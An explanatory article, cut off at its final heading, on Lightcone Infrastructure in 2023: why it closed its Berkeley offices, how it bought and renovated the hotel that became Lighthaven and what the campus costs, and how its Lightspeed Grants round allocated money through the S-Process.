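# Lightcone Infrastructure in 2023: Closing the Berkeley Offices, Opening Lighthaven and Running Lightspeed Grants

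## What Lightcone was, and why it closed its Berkeley offices

Lightcone Infrastructure is an organisation in Berkeley, California, that runs the online forum LessWrong and builds offices, venues and grantmaking software for people who work on risks from advanced AI. Oliver Habryka leads it. It grew out of the rationality community, a loose network of people interested in clear reasoning who first gathered around the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI. LessWrong opened in 2009 as that community's meeting place and became one of the main places to discuss AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend.

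LessWrong had nearly died by the mid-2010s. Its members wrote 3,002 posts in 2011 but 1,303 in 2016, according to a count in the comments under Habryka and Ben Pace's *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023). Habryka formed a team in 2017 to revive the forum, and by 2022 the yearly total had risen to 4,538. The team had also taken on grantmaking software, retreats, meetups and a new office, according to Habryka's *The LessWrong Team is now Lightcone Infrastructure, come work with us!* (2021). Its old name no longer fitted this wider work, and it announced the new one on 1 October 2021, according to LessWrong's *Lightcone Infrastructure* (2021). Habryka was confident at the time. He wrote that rationalists, effective altruists and longtermists had "achieved an enormous amount", and he invited applications from people who wanted to build a campus for a thousand.

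Effective altruists (EAs) try to find, and then fund or carry out, the ways of doing the most good with a given amount of money or effort. Some prioritize global health or animal welfare. Others, called longtermists, argue that nearly everyone who will ever live may live in the far future, so preventing human extinction matters more than almost anything else. Many of them think AI is the most likely cause of extinction. Lightcone got most of its money from longtermist funders. The largest was Open Philanthropy, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn gave on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and the FTX Future Fund gave in 2022.

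The Future Fund's money came from Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist since his student days who had gone into finance to give his earnings away. His cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, had secretly lent billions of dollars of its customers' deposits to his trading firm, Alameda Research. When customers rushed to withdraw in early November 2022, FTX could not pay them. It filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, and the Future Fund ended. A year later, a New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. Effective altruists had lost a large funder, and they also had to ask whether the movement's habits of thought had helped to produce the fraud.

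### The offices

Lightcone opened its offices in August 2021 in a WeWork, a building that rents out furnished offices on short terms. Habryka and Pace did not yet know whether people working on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something close to it) wanted a shared office, and WeWork let them find out quickly because the space was running in three weeks. *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* estimates that the rent was about one and a half times what it needed to be. Lightcone kept paying it for about a year while the team looked for a permanent home.

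Three organisations had their main office there: FAR, which does alignment research; AI Impacts, which studies how and when advanced AI might arrive; and Encultured, a start-up. A hundred or more people had roughly permanent access, including independent researchers and, for some months, participants in SERI MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to alignment research with experienced mentors. Lightcone charged them nothing. It also ran two houses, the Lighthouses, where visitors from out of town could book a room for up to three weeks. Habryka and Pace guess that 500 to 600 people ever used the offices, including guests and people who came to parties, because the keycard system recorded only members.

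Pace wrote that he and his colleagues admitted people whose work on existential risk they respected, as well as people and organisations "in good standing" among EAs and longtermists. Good standing could come from widely read research, a record of making things happen, or a large grant from Open Philanthropy or FTX. They kept out people who had broken important norms, for instance by lying or committing sexual assault, and people whom many others would find repellent or frightening to work beside. Pace wrote that good standing had dominated his choices in the previous twelve months.

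The offices cost about $1.4 million a year. Rent was $70,000 a month, food and drink about $35,000 and contractors about $5,000, and Lightcone's own staff time added about $75,000 a year. One commenter arrived at $2.2 million by reading the yearly staff figure as a monthly one. Spending ran above the $1.4 million rate for a while because Lightcone rented a second floor for five or six months, and the team later guessed that the whole venture had cost closer to $3 million. Pace did not think money had much to do with the closure, and he expected that Open Philanthropy would have kept paying.

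### How the closing went

Lightcone had planned to move the offices into the Rose Garden Inn, a hotel it was renovating. In the weeks before the announcement, Pace interviewed the heads of the three resident organisations and thirteen individual members, for about 45 minutes each, about how a closure would affect them. He became more hopeful about building such places in future, because he heard about good effects that were new to him.

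He announced the closure on the offices' Slack on 26 January 2023, with a statement from Habryka and a separate channel for questions. Both men then wrote longer explanations in that channel. On 14 March they published the messages on LessWrong, almost unedited. The offices' last day was Friday 24 March, and there was a goodbye party.

The post is a collection of chat messages, so much of it is rough, as its authors admitted. One reader complained that a post about closing offices had buried something as significant as the possibility that EA and the rationality community had been "incredibly net negative". A team member replied that they were still working out what they thought and had wanted to share their reasoning without first composing an official position.

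### Habryka's case

An office helps the people in it work faster and meet one another, so its value depends on what they are doing. Habryka had assumed that the whole network of EA, alignment and rationalist groups was "roughly on track to solve the world's most important problems". If it was, giving it more resources and fixing its problems would be among the best things anyone could do. By January 2023 he no longer believed the network was on track.

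He thought harm from the network had become likely enough that he could not justify spending so much effort and money on something that sped up everything around it more or less indiscriminately, though he did not conclude that the network was doing harm. This position is easier to defend than a verdict against the movement, since it requires only serious doubt about whether the effect was good or bad, and an inability to speed up the good parts selectively. He also thought it quite likely that he would one day return to building for this community with fresh conviction.

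FTX was the obvious reason for doubt. Habryka thought its scale was somewhat unusual but its causes much less so. He believed that a loose attitude to honesty and the aggressive pursuit of plans on naive consequentialist grounds (adding up the expected benefits and overriding ordinary rules) were not far from normal in the wider movement. His message contains little evidence for this, mostly links to his earlier comments, and he said he was not confident of the details.

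He was more specific about AI. Alignment researchers had developed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models on people's ratings of their answers. Habryka guessed that RLHF had removed an obstacle to selling these models, had drawn in a lot of investment and might have set off a race between Microsoft and Google. He believed that people and ideas from the community had played a substantial part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, then the three leading AI laboratories, and said he would feel better about a world without any of them. As he understood it, Anthropic planned to do a lot of capabilities research (work that makes AI systems more powerful) to gain influence later, and then to behave better than the others. Such a plan depends on the character of the company's leaders, which Habryka felt only slightly better able to judge than he had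 been with FTX's leaders.

Habryka's worries predated the collapse of FTX. He had written a list of seventeen of them in October 2022, a month before the exchange failed, and he posted it on Slack as his second message. In it he called much alignment research "suspiciously indistinguishable from capabilities research", and suspected that researchers liked doing work that counted as both because the alignment label brought them credit with EAs. He thought that a large share of people in the field were mainly trying to make alignment "seem legit" rather than solve it. It also seemed to him that talking about the danger of AI had made more people want to build it.

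Other items concern status, and these bear most directly on the offices. Money and prestige had come into the Bay Area, and Habryka felt anxious about being left out of some inner circle, even though he had founded the offices. He feared that they had cemented a social hierarchy based on little that he valued. He had felt strong pressure to keep out people who were interesting but a bit awkward, had given in to it, and now thought this "probably a terrible mistake". Several alignment researchers had told him that they thought better away from Berkeley, though he did not know whether their output bore this out. He also wrote that some of his gloom might be the common resentment people feel when their social world turns professional and loses what they liked about it.

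### Pace's reasons

Pace shared much of this, but he also had complaints about offices in general. With a second site to run, he reckoned that he had to spend at least a fifth of his week at the offices, and ideally half, to know how they were working. Once he and his colleagues had promised people desks, their main job was to stay out of the way, which left little room to try other ways of improving how members thought and worked. SERI MATS participants stayed for two and a half months, but he would rather have met them at a four-day workshop and then backed the best few. He pictured replacing the offices with something like a continuous festival of workshops and retreats, perhaps with a small office attached.

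His sharpest disappointment was that members invested so little in one another. He had hoped for a common spirit, which he judged partly by whether people made songs, stories and in-jokes about the place, and he saw early on that they would not. There were exceptions, such as Alex Mennen's series of maths talks and the work of the teams on shard theory, an approach to how values form in learning systems. But few new projects came from collaborations there, except between people who already had a long history together.

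Pace was as gloomy as Habryka about the wider movement. The projects he thought had gained most from it, including FTX, OpenAI, Anthropic and the Centre for Effective Altruism, did not seem to him to embody integrity or truth-seeking. Those that did, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had closed or lacked support. He also saw more careerists. One member told him that it was often impossible to tell whether a newcomer was curious about research or working out how the rewards were handed out, because the questions sounded the same. Pace remembered someone who was looking for "The next Eliezer Yudkowsky or Paul Christiano" (Christiano is a prominent alignment researcher). When he asked what they wanted to replicate about Yudkowsky, they admitted to knowing little about him. A colleague often used the same phrase.

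Pace later distinguished his motive from Habryka's in the comments. He had thought the offices worth running for most of the time, even in the last six months, and wanted to stop mainly because he believed the team could do something greater. Habryka wanted to step back from the whole network and ask whether its resources were improving the world at all. Pace's reasons apply to this kind of office in particular and would hold even if the movement were healthy, while Habryka's would count against many other things one might build for the same people.

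### What the replies did to the case

A commenter named Thomas divided the field's organisations into those trying to make progress on alignment and those trying to make it seem legitimate, and thought Habryka had the proportions wrong. Thomas put 10 to 20 per cent of the field in the second group. Habryka, going by funding and full-time staff, put about 70 per cent there, including everything at DeepMind. Rohin Shah, who worked on alignment at DeepMind, called that "pretty wild". He estimated in the comments to *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* that such work took up about 10 per cent of the effort of DeepMind's two alignment teams. The share had been nearer 20 per cent during a project to collect examples of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that fits its training but then pursues the wrong thing in other situations. He also said the work was worth doing.

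Habryka replied that he had got his picture from conversations with Shah. Shah thought he had probably been describing his collaborators on that one project, and Habryka agreed this was the most likely explanation. So the first-hand testimony about DeepMind contradicts Habryka. He still had a point about the teams' motives, as opposed to how they spent their hours. Asked in effect how much of their motivation was to convince others, Shah doubted that anyone could measure it and guessed between 10 and 50 per cent. Part of the remaining gap comes from whom they counted. Habryka included people who had taken grants to do PhDs and the many Anthropic staff who build models, while Thomas seems to have meant a narrower group. The 70 per cent figure is an impression of a very broadly defined field, so it is weak evidence.

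The claim that the community hastened advanced AI matters much more, but participants could only guess at the effect. One put the speed-up at about five years in expectation. Another gave only a 3 per cent chance that it exceeded a decade. A third had assumed that people meant ten to forty years, and thought five extra years would not obviously be worth losing the whole history of LessWrong, including the first clear statements of the alignment problem. The most careful objection was that cheaper hardware would have led someone to the same methods anyway, so without the community, advanced AI would have arrived less than four years later and with even less concern for safety. If that is right, having laboratories that at least profess to care about the danger may have been worth the lost time. This doesn't refute Habryka, who claimed only to have doubts, but it makes those doubts much less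 alarming.

Members also defended the offices. A SERI MATS participant who had spent a summer there said that talking to so many alignment researchers had more than tripled their rate of learning. This is one person's impression, and they were comparing the office with a place that had no alignment researchers, so it shows the value of being around other researchers more than the value of this particular office. It suggests that Pace, who was looking for songs and grand ambitions, may have undercounted a more ordinary benefit. It does not answer Habryka's argument, because faster learning is good only if the learners go on to do good work.

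Another commenter doubted that the offices were good value even on friendly assumptions. If thirty people worked there full time and each would have been a third less productive elsewhere, the offices added ten months of work for each month of rent and food, while the same money could support fifty new people in Europe. The commenter used an inflated cost of $185,000 a month. At the correct figure of about $116,000, the money would support around thirty people, which is still three times as many months of work. Pace answered that people will always take free money and nominally try to please whoever gives it, but that getting them to do specific, hard things is far more difficult. He said that only a few SERI MATS participants had written great LessWrong posts. He thought free offices made sense only where good teams and good incentives already existed, and Habryka no longer believed that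 they did.

Several readers could not see how an office in Berkeley led to the harms on Habryka's list, some of which, like training models on text from the internet, have nothing to do with office space. Pace explained that a clever, charismatic person with terrible ethics could gain good standing among effective altruists, use it to get into the office, recruit talented people there who want to do good, and then use them for something corrupt. He expected that if the offices had existed five years earlier and Bankman-Fried had asked to work there, he would have let him, which is believable given Lightcone's admission rules.

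It also invites the objection that Lightcone could have been more selective. A commenter who recruits people to alignment work in France had assumed that Lightcone was already screening out effective altruists with bad ideas. He or she was surprised to read, in a reply from one of the post's authors, that a huge part of what the offices did was lead people to jobs at places like OpenAI and Anthropic, and asked why Lightcone didn't just stop doing that. Pace answered that Lightcone had set out to support the EA community and that it was not for Lightcone alone to decide who belonged to it. He had asked himself what a good custodian of the community would do with the space, and so had made a point of welcoming people such as the first effective altruist from some country, even when they did not excite him. He then compared Lightcone to a well-run department of a company whose chief executive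 is stealing. The department's staff may like their own choices, but their work still sustains the company.

The first half of that answer explains the admissions policy but doesn't show that Lightcone had to have it. Nobody had made Lightcone responsible for the community, and Pace had written in January that he wanted "a far more discerning boundary". The comparison with a company is stronger, because it would apply even if everyone in the office were excellent. But it would seem to apply to LessWrong too, and Habryka told commenters that he was very unlikely to cut back much on the forum, which he said seemed to have helped more than anything else he had worked on. In practice, then, he was judging each project separately, and he judged the offices unfavorably.

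A researcher who had worked in the offices since shortly after they opened thought part of the trouble was that they were free, which meant there would always be a queue and somebody would have to turn people away. The Lightcone team had been deciding whom to turn away based on people's standing, and this had worn the team out. The researcher suggested charging rent, even if it was heavily subsidised, and letting members pay to bring guests.

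Closing the offices probably did little to slow the people who worked there. One commenter's understanding was that the resident organisations raised money for a new office within a few weeks, from the same pool of funders that supported Lightcone.

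## How a run-down hotel became Lighthaven

When Lightcone closed its offices in March 2023, it already owned the Rose Garden Inn, a hotel within walking distance of the University of California's Berkeley campus. JLL's *Rose Garden Inn* (2021), an estate agent's sale brochure, listed forty guest rooms on about three-quarters of an acre, with permission to build seventeen more. The hotel was badly run down, and during the pandemic its rooms had gone for as little as $70 a night, among the cheapest in Berkeley.

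### Why Lightcone bought it

In June 2023, Pace explained why he wanted to own a building. An owner can nail whiteboards along every wall, or turn a four-person office into a four-person bedroom, without asking anyone. A landlord would forbid much of this. At the last office building Pace used, fire rules about lighting had ruled out even a fully dark nap room. A chain hotel would not let a team keep a room as its office for three months, and most houses were far too small.

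He also cared about how the place looked. The inn had oddly shaped rooms, old wood and a large private garden, and he believed this kind of beauty made people more willing to keep thinking about an idea for a long time, though he offered no evidence for it. The separate buildings meant that the site could host a closed retreat, working research teams and a weekly lunch for a hundred people at the same time.

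Lightcone had considered other places. In 2022 it nearly rented an office building, but walked away when the landlord revealed at the last minute that the lift would be out of use for the first two months and refused to negotiate. The other places that Pace considered beautiful enough, and that Lightcone would have had enough freedom to alter, were religious. Two were theological schools. The third had advertised itself as a coworking space, but when Pace and Habryka visited, they found a Buddhist college with golden statues in a temple room under a 40-foot ceiling. One of the three was not really for sale, and Lightcone would have had to share either of the others with a religious group.

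The Rose Garden Inn cost $16.5 million. Slimrock Investments, a Singapore company owned by Jaan Tallinn, lent Lightcone $20 million, which covered the price and $3.5 million of repairs. Lightcone pays 5 per cent interest, or $1 million a year, and these payments do not reduce the debt. The loan is secured on the hotel, so Slimrock can claim the property if Lightcone stops paying. The county's records also list an assignment of rents, which gives a lender a claim on a property's income. A LessWrong reader who posted the question *Who is Slimrock Investments Pte. Ltd* inferred from this entry that Slimrock had financed the purchase.

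Lightcone completed the purchase around 4 November 2022. FTX filed for bankruptcy a week later, and its estate went on to claim that Lightcone had bought the hotel partly with FTX money.

### A different purpose after FTX

Habryka said that the original reasoning for moving the offices into the inn was almost purely financial. On that reasoning, buying made sense even compared only with renting office space where Lightcone already was. He did not expect the campus to cover its costs. According to Lightcone Infrastructure's *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people* (2024), FTX never gave money directly for Lighthaven but encouraged Lightcone to expand aggressively. Habryka later guessed that, judging by how it turned out, the purchase would have made sense even without FTX, but that nobody would have been willing to risk funding it.

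By the summer of 2023 the offices had closed, and a commenter asked Habryka what Lighthaven was now for. He still thought that newcomers to alignment learned much better from peers and mentors they met in person. He also wanted a culture deliberately separate from the wider EA movement and less easily "swept up in respectability cascades", in which people trust someone because others seem to. He liked having short events and long-term offices on one site, because Lightcone could meet many people and then invite a few of them to stay. This arrangement was close to the "ongoing festival" that Pace had wished for in January.

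The point about mentors would have justified the old offices just as well. The other two address what Habryka thought had gone wrong there, and they depend on whether Lightcone has become better at choosing people.

### Renovation and opening

Lightcone Infrastructure's team, which had mostly built websites until then, managed the renovation. The builders found much more water damage and mould than Habryka had expected, and he put the final cost at around the 85th percentile of his estimates. Lightcone reported a cost of about $6 million. Habryka elsewhere gave a total of $7 million to $8 million, which included $1.2 million for a property next door. Tallinn's loan paid for $3.5 million of the renovation, and most of the other $3 million or so came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Open Philanthropy.

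Habryka took many of his design ideas from the architect Christopher Alexander, whose book *A Pattern Language* describes arrangements of rooms and buildings that help people live and work together. Habryka wanted conversations of two to six people, so the campus is full of nooks, indoors and out, that comfortably seat at most about eight. At an ordinary conference centre, people talk standing in hallways, where nothing stops a conversation from growing to twenty.

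In June 2023 the renovation was almost finished, and Lightcone expected to host many of that summer's SERI MATS participants. In September the prediction-market company Manifold held a forecasting conference, Manifest 2023, at Lighthaven. One attendee described the campus as an excellent house-party venue crossed with Disneyland. That autumn Lightcone offered the site to the public in *The Lighthaven Campus is open for bookings*, at prices meant to split the difference between its costs and what the space was worth to the customer.

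Lightcone Infrastructure quoted roughly $100 to $250 per person per day for retreats and conferences, and $25 to $75 per person for parties. Projects that Lightcone thought were good for the world could get large discounts or pay nothing. Customers whose best alternative was much more expensive might pay more than the list price.

The announcement lists seven buildings, named in alphabetical order from the Atrium to the Guesthouse, which is a block away. Pace had counted five a few months before. Estimates of the floor area also differ. In June 2023 Habryka gave 20,000 square feet indoors and another 20,000 of usable outdoor space, while Pace guessed 24,000 indoors. Lightcone's later appeals describe a campus of about 30,000 square feet. The comparisons below use Habryka's 20,000 because he used it in his own cost estimate.

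When Lightcone advertised the campus on the EA Forum, a reader asked whether people really thought buying it was morally different from buying Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford. Effective Ventures, the charity behind several EA organisations, had bought the abbey as a conference venue in 2022, and critics had called it a castle and an embarrassment. The reader suspected that complaints about how the purchase looked had partly caused the bad publicity they warned of.

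One reply credited Lightcone with being open about its plans from early on, and guessed that the abbey would have gone over much better if its buyers had done the same. Another said that effective altruists had never agreed that the abbey was a mistake, since a charity can resell a building and recover part of the cost. That defence applies to both purchases, but its strength depends on the resale price. Openness affects how people receive a purchase more than whether it was wise. Whether Lighthaven was a wise purchase depends largely on what the campus costs to run and what it earns.

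### What Habryka thought it would cost

In June 2023 Habryka estimated that the campus cost about $1.15 million a year. He spread the $3.5 million of building work that had not raised the property's value over the seven years he expected Lightcone to use the campus, or $500,000 a year. Upkeep added $700,000. He assumed that the property, worth about $19 million, would gain 5 per cent a year, or $950,000, which would offset all but $50,000 of the $1 million in interest. These rounded figures add up to $1.25 million, slightly more than his total.

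Without the assumed gain in value, the same figures come to $2.2 million a year. This total is recalculated from Habryka's numbers and he did not publish it, but it is closer to the cash Lightcone had to find. It also changes how the campus compares with renting.

| Space | Cost per year | Indoor area (sq ft) | Cost per sq ft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two floors of the WeWork | $1.2 million | 14,000 | $86 |
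| Ordinary Berkeley lease, list price | $780,000–$900,000 | 20,000 | $39–$45 |
| Lighthaven, Habryka's estimate | $1.15 million | 20,000 | $58 |
| Lighthaven with no gain in value (recalculated) | $2.2 million | 20,000 | $110 |

In Habryka's estimated cost comparison, Lighthaven comes out well ahead of the WeWork. A commenter who had been looking for offices in Berkeley that year objected that WeWork charges a large premium for short terms and services, and supplied prices for an ordinary lease. Habryka agreed that this was also a reasonable comparison, but pointed out that his figure included utilities and servicing, which an ordinary lease does not. He didn't know how much those would add. The table also leaves out the value of the garden, the bedrooms and the freedom to rebuild.

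Whether buying Lighthaven is cheaper than renting depends heavily on property prices. Lighthaven costs less per indoor square foot than the WeWork if its value rises by at least 2.6 per cent a year. To match the most expensive ordinary lease, before services, its value would have to rise by almost 7 per cent a year.

There was little sign of such a rise by late 2024. Habryka guessed then that most buyers would turn the campus back into an ordinary hotel, discard most of the improvements and pay perhaps $15 million, which is less than Lightcone had paid. He preferred a value of $20 million, because someone else could presumably make money from weddings and corporate events there, but he accepted that reasonable people could disagree. At $20 million, he reckoned that Lightcone was about $2.5 million worse off than if it had kept the old offices over the same period. At $15 million, it would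 be $7.5 million worse off.

Tallinn bears a cost as well. Habryka thought Tallinn had probably been earning 10 to 20 per cent a year on his other investments, which on $20 million would be $2 million to $4 million a year. Lightcone pays him $1 million a year, and some of the difference might otherwise have gone to work on AI risk. Habryka guessed that the benefit of moving money out of cryptocurrency and technology shares outweighed this loss. But he was not at all confident, and he said the question could easily matter more than everything else in the calculation.

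### How the forecasts turned out

The 2023 estimate left out the money that other people would pay to use the campus, which became very important. Lightcone has since published forecasts and results that include this income. It made the 2025 forecast in this table in late 2024.

| $ million | 2024 forecast | 2024 result | 2025 forecast | 2025 result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upkeep and running costs | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
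| Interest | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Revenue | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Loss | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 |

In 2024 revenue and costs each exceeded Lightcone's forecast by $800,000, so the loss matched the forecast. Lightcone said that part of the extra spending went on improvements, and that the campus was out of operation for a substantial part of the year. Lightcone also postponed paying that year's interest until 2025, which helped its bank balance but did not reduce the loss.

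Lightcone Infrastructure expected the campus to break even in 2025. In December 2025 it reported that the campus had instead lost about $400,000, although revenue was well above the forecast. The loss was still smaller than the $600,000 Lightcone had originally projected for the year. The campus's costs included about $300,000 in property tax, from which Lightcone had applied for an exemption. If the application succeeds, the county will refund the tax and the campus will have come close to breaking even.

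In both years, costs exceeded their forecasts by at least as much as income did. A busier venue needs more cleaners, porters and repairs, so high demand doesn't guarantee that the campus will cover its costs. Still, income from customers has largely replaced the rise in property value that Habryka once counted on to offset the expense. Adding his figure of $500,000 a year for construction to the losses, the campus cost about $1.3 million in 2024 and $900,000 in 2025, without assuming any gain in value. Those totals are close to his 2023 estimate.

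Lightcone expected revenue to grow by only $100,000 to $200,000 in 2026 because MATS, as SERI MATS is now called, was moving to a space of its own. MATS had booked the campus for five months of 2025 and paid about $1.2 million, more than a third of the year's revenue. It paid less per day than almost any other customer, so Lightcone expected to earn more without it eventually, but not within a year. By June 2026, the projected revenue for the year was $3.5 million, slightly less than the campus cost in 2025, and there were few bookings for the autumn.

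A campus that loses money can still be worth having if its users gain more than it costs. In 2024, Lightcone tried to measure this through its pricing. It asked organisers it already knew for the most they would pay before choosing their next-best venue, estimated what the event would cost Lightcone to host, and charged the midpoint. On average, organisers put the value at twice the hosting cost. At that ratio, an event that cost $100 to host was worth $200 to its organiser, who paid $150, making the value a third more than the price. If the same ratio held for every booking, the $3.1 million of event revenue that Lightcone projected for 2025 would represent about $4.1 million of value, compared with costs of $3.6 million.

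Organisers who name a lower figure pay less, so they have a reason to understate the venue's value, which would make the estimate too low. The estimate could also be too high, because Lightcone took a ratio from organisations it had existing relationships with and applied it to all its customers, including some who may have been nearly indifferent between Lighthaven and a hotel. Lightcone also acknowledged that value to an organiser benefits the world only if the event is worth holding. Customers do seem to like the venue. At conferences where Lightcone managed to ask, people rated it 9.4 out of 10 on average, and the organisers of every annual conference held there had wanted to come back.

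### The old offices again?

The person who questioned Habryka about the inn's costs in June 2023 had assumed, from how he closed the offices, that he no longer wanted to host office space. The assumption was natural, since the inn was a bigger and more beautiful building for many of the same people.

Habryka answered that far fewer people would work there than the hundred or more who had access to the old offices, and that Lightcone would choose them more carefully. In June 2023 he named three of the few people who had desks at the inn and said he expected the number to grow slowly. At the end of 2024 Lightcone listed six people it supported permanently. Habryka also said that he might drop the office plan and only run events, because he did not want working at the Rose Garden to become "some kind of status marker".

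The small numbers make it easier for Lightcone to know what its residents are doing, which Pace found hard at the WeWork, but they may not do much about status. Lightcone plans for many visitors to pass through the campus and for the best of them to stay, first for weeks or months and then for years. Being one of six people invited to stay, out of thousands of visitors, is surely a stronger mark of standing than having a keycard that a hundred others also had.

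Most people who use Lighthaven come for events, and the main difference from the offices is that event organisers usually pay. A Lightcone employee wrote on the EA Forum of being happy to trade with anyone regardless of worldview, and said that shared views mostly affected which events Lightcone would subsidise. Early customers who praised the venue included a senior staff member at the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the organisations whose integrity Pace had doubted. Charging customers means Lightcone no longer spends its own money on whoever is in good standing. But it can still end up helping people whose work it thinks may be harmful, which was Habryka's original worry. Donors have still covered part of the cost because the campus has run at a loss.

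## How Lightspeed Grants chose what to fund

On 7 June 2023, with the hotel almost finished, Lightcone opened a grant round called Lightspeed Grants. Habryka had spent more than five years judging applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and the Long-Term Future Fund, which pools money from many donors. In *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)* (2023), he wrote that a grantmaker could choose better projects than these funds did and give applicants a better experience.

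Application forms tended to be needlessly complicated, and applicants often waited months without hearing anything. A team whose trial had gone well could not continue until it knew whether it had money. Donors made the wait longer by playing what Habryka called "donor-chicken," each holding back to see whether another would fund a project first. Their options were also poor. They could fund friends and acquaintances, start a foundation, or give to a fund and learn little about where the money went. Habryka wanted donors to be able to read the applications, follow evaluators they trusted and fund projects directly.

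### The terms

Lightcone announced a budget of $5 million, with Jaan Tallinn as the main funder. Applicants could ask for anything from $5,000 to $5 million, and Habryka thought applying would take only one or two hours. The deadline was 6 July. He promised answers within 60 days, around the start of August, or within 14 days of applying if people had an urgent need and chose a faster route called venture grants. Individuals and charities could apply, and Hack Club Bank would act as fiscal sponsor, holding the money for projects without charitable status.

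The round was mainly for work on AI risk, preventing new pathogens, better reasoning by powerful decision-makers, and ideas that might change people's view of the future. Habryka listed past awards by the two older funds as examples of grants he liked. They ranged from $13,000 for a group developing a self-administered COVID vaccine to $524,000 for FAR, one of the residents of the old offices.

The form seems to have been short. Austin Chen, a co-founder of the prediction-market company Manifold, published his application, in which he summarised the project mostly by linking to a forum post. Lightcone wanted salaried applicants to budget for taxes, and a reader objected that working these out could easily take more than two hours. Habryka agreed that it could, and told people to apply anyway.

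### How the money was divided

Lightspeed used the S-Process, short for "simulation process", which Lightcone had built with SFF. About five evaluators judged the applications. Lightcone and the funders chose the evaluators for their general reasoning ability and for knowing many of the applicants or their referees. Each funder decided how much money each evaluator should distribute.

Evaluators then used a graphical tool to draw a curve for each project, showing how much good they thought each further dollar would do. An evaluator might think that a researcher's first $50,000, which pays a salary, is worth a great deal, and that the next $50,000, for an assistant, is worth much less. Together the curves give an order of spending, because the evaluator's next dollar always goes wherever it would do the most good. Habryka described the calculation that follows in four steps:

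1. The software works out what each evaluator would fund if nobody else were taking part.
2. Where several evaluators have paid for the same dollar of a project's funding, each gets back a share. If four of them give a project $1,000 each, the project keeps $1,000 and each evaluator gets back $750.
3. Each evaluator spends the refund on whatever comes next in their order.
4. The software repeats these steps until the refunds are close to zero.

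Suppose Alice and Bob have $100,000 each. Both want to give $60,000 to project P and the remaining $40,000 to a favourite of their own. If they both sent the money, P would get $120,000, twice what either thought it should have. Under the refund method, each gets back $30,000 of their $60,000 and spends it on a third choice.

| Project | From Alice | From Bob | Project receives |
|---|---|---|---|
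| P, first choice of both | $30,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 |
| Alice's second choice | $40,000 | – | $40,000 |
| Bob's second choice | – | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Alice's third choice | $30,000 | – | $30,000 |
| Bob's third choice | – | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Total | $100,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 |

P gets the right amount, and Alice and Bob still spend the full $200,000. If they have the same third choice, they overlap again. That project keeps $30,000, and each of them gets back $15,000 to spend on a fourth choice. If they keep agreeing, the refunds keep halving, to $7,500, then $3,750, and the sixth refund is less than $1,000 each. Two evaluators who agreed about everything would fund a single list with their combined $200,000, just as one person with all the money would.

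The method removes much of the incentive for donor-chicken, though not all of it, because evaluators who back the same project split its cost. If Bob guesses that Alice will fund P, he can leave it off his list. Alice then pays the whole $60,000, and Bob has $100,000 for his other choices instead of $70,000. Habryka acknowledged this kind of gaming in Chen's *Podcast: Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects* (2026). His remedy is to have funders read the evaluators' reasoning and see which grants would follow from it before they decide how much to give through each evaluator. Funders can also withdraw altogether.

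Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who has served as an SFF evaluator four times, wrote in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that people can game the system somewhat, but not without being obvious. That may be true of an evaluator who praises a project in discussion and then gives it nothing, but an evaluator who stays quiet about the project is much harder to tell from one who honestly thinks little of it. So the method depends on honest evaluators and attentive funders, and Habryka admitted that it also rests on "somewhat dubious but probably not too terrible assumptions".

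### The relation to SFF

A reader asked how Lightspeed differed from SFF apart from its speed, since the two had the same main funder and apparently the same method. Habryka called Lightspeed a kind of spin-off of SFF. None of Lightspeed's evaluators had served in SFF's previous round or would serve in its next one, so he thought it well worth applying to both. He also wanted more competition between ways of distributing money from Tallinn and other funders, and expected the two programmes to diverge in later rounds.

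Venture grants also relied on SFF, which already had a group of speculation grantors. Each had a budget they could give away without waiting for a round or for anyone's agreement, and Lightcone let them spend it on Lightspeed applicants. The evaluators would later judge these grants, and each grantor's budget would grow or shrink depending on how well they had chosen. Lightcone planned to recruit its own grantors for the next round.

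According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF, 2023), Lightspeed settled its amounts first and SFF took them into account in its own round, so that the two rounds would not pay for the same project twice.

### Demand and delays

Lightcone received about 600 requests, totalling about $150 million at the amounts applicants normally wanted and $350 million at the most they could use. Habryka found $15 million to $20 million of grants that met the standard he had applied at the older funds, and guessed that with more time he could have found another $5 million to $10 million. He expected to give away $5 million to $10 million. These are one person's judgements, but even his low estimate of $15 million in good grants was three times the announced budget.

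Before the round, a reader complained that EA organisations often promise to reply by a certain date and then don't, and asked why Lightspeed would be different. Habryka thought the criticism was fair, but he was quite confident that Lightspeed would reply around the start of August, because the evaluation process more or less required it.

Habryka nearly kept to the promised 60 days. On 29 July he told applicants to expect a final decision on 14 August and the money by the end of the month. That meant a wait of 39 days for those who applied on the last day and 68 days for those who applied on the first. Some decisions went out earlier. Lightcone's records show an email on 8 August to an applicant who had proposed monitoring wastewater in Nigeria, but it bounced. He was still waiting several months later when he asked about it in the comments, and Habryka apologised and sent him the email's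 contents.

The 14-day promise is harder to check. Habryka later recalled that everybody had heard within two weeks whether they would get a venture grant. But on 29 July, 23 days after applications closed, he emailed more than 200 people who had applied for both a venture grant and the main round to say that the time for venture grants was over. Either they had already had an answer of some kind, or he remembered the process as faster than it was. One commenter on the EA Forum thought that the decisions had taken longer than expected but that Lightcone had handled the delay well, and much better than the Long-Term Future Fund had handled its own.

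Another reader had joked at the launch that the name should be "Quite Fast Grants", because light speed suggested about a day.

### Who got the money

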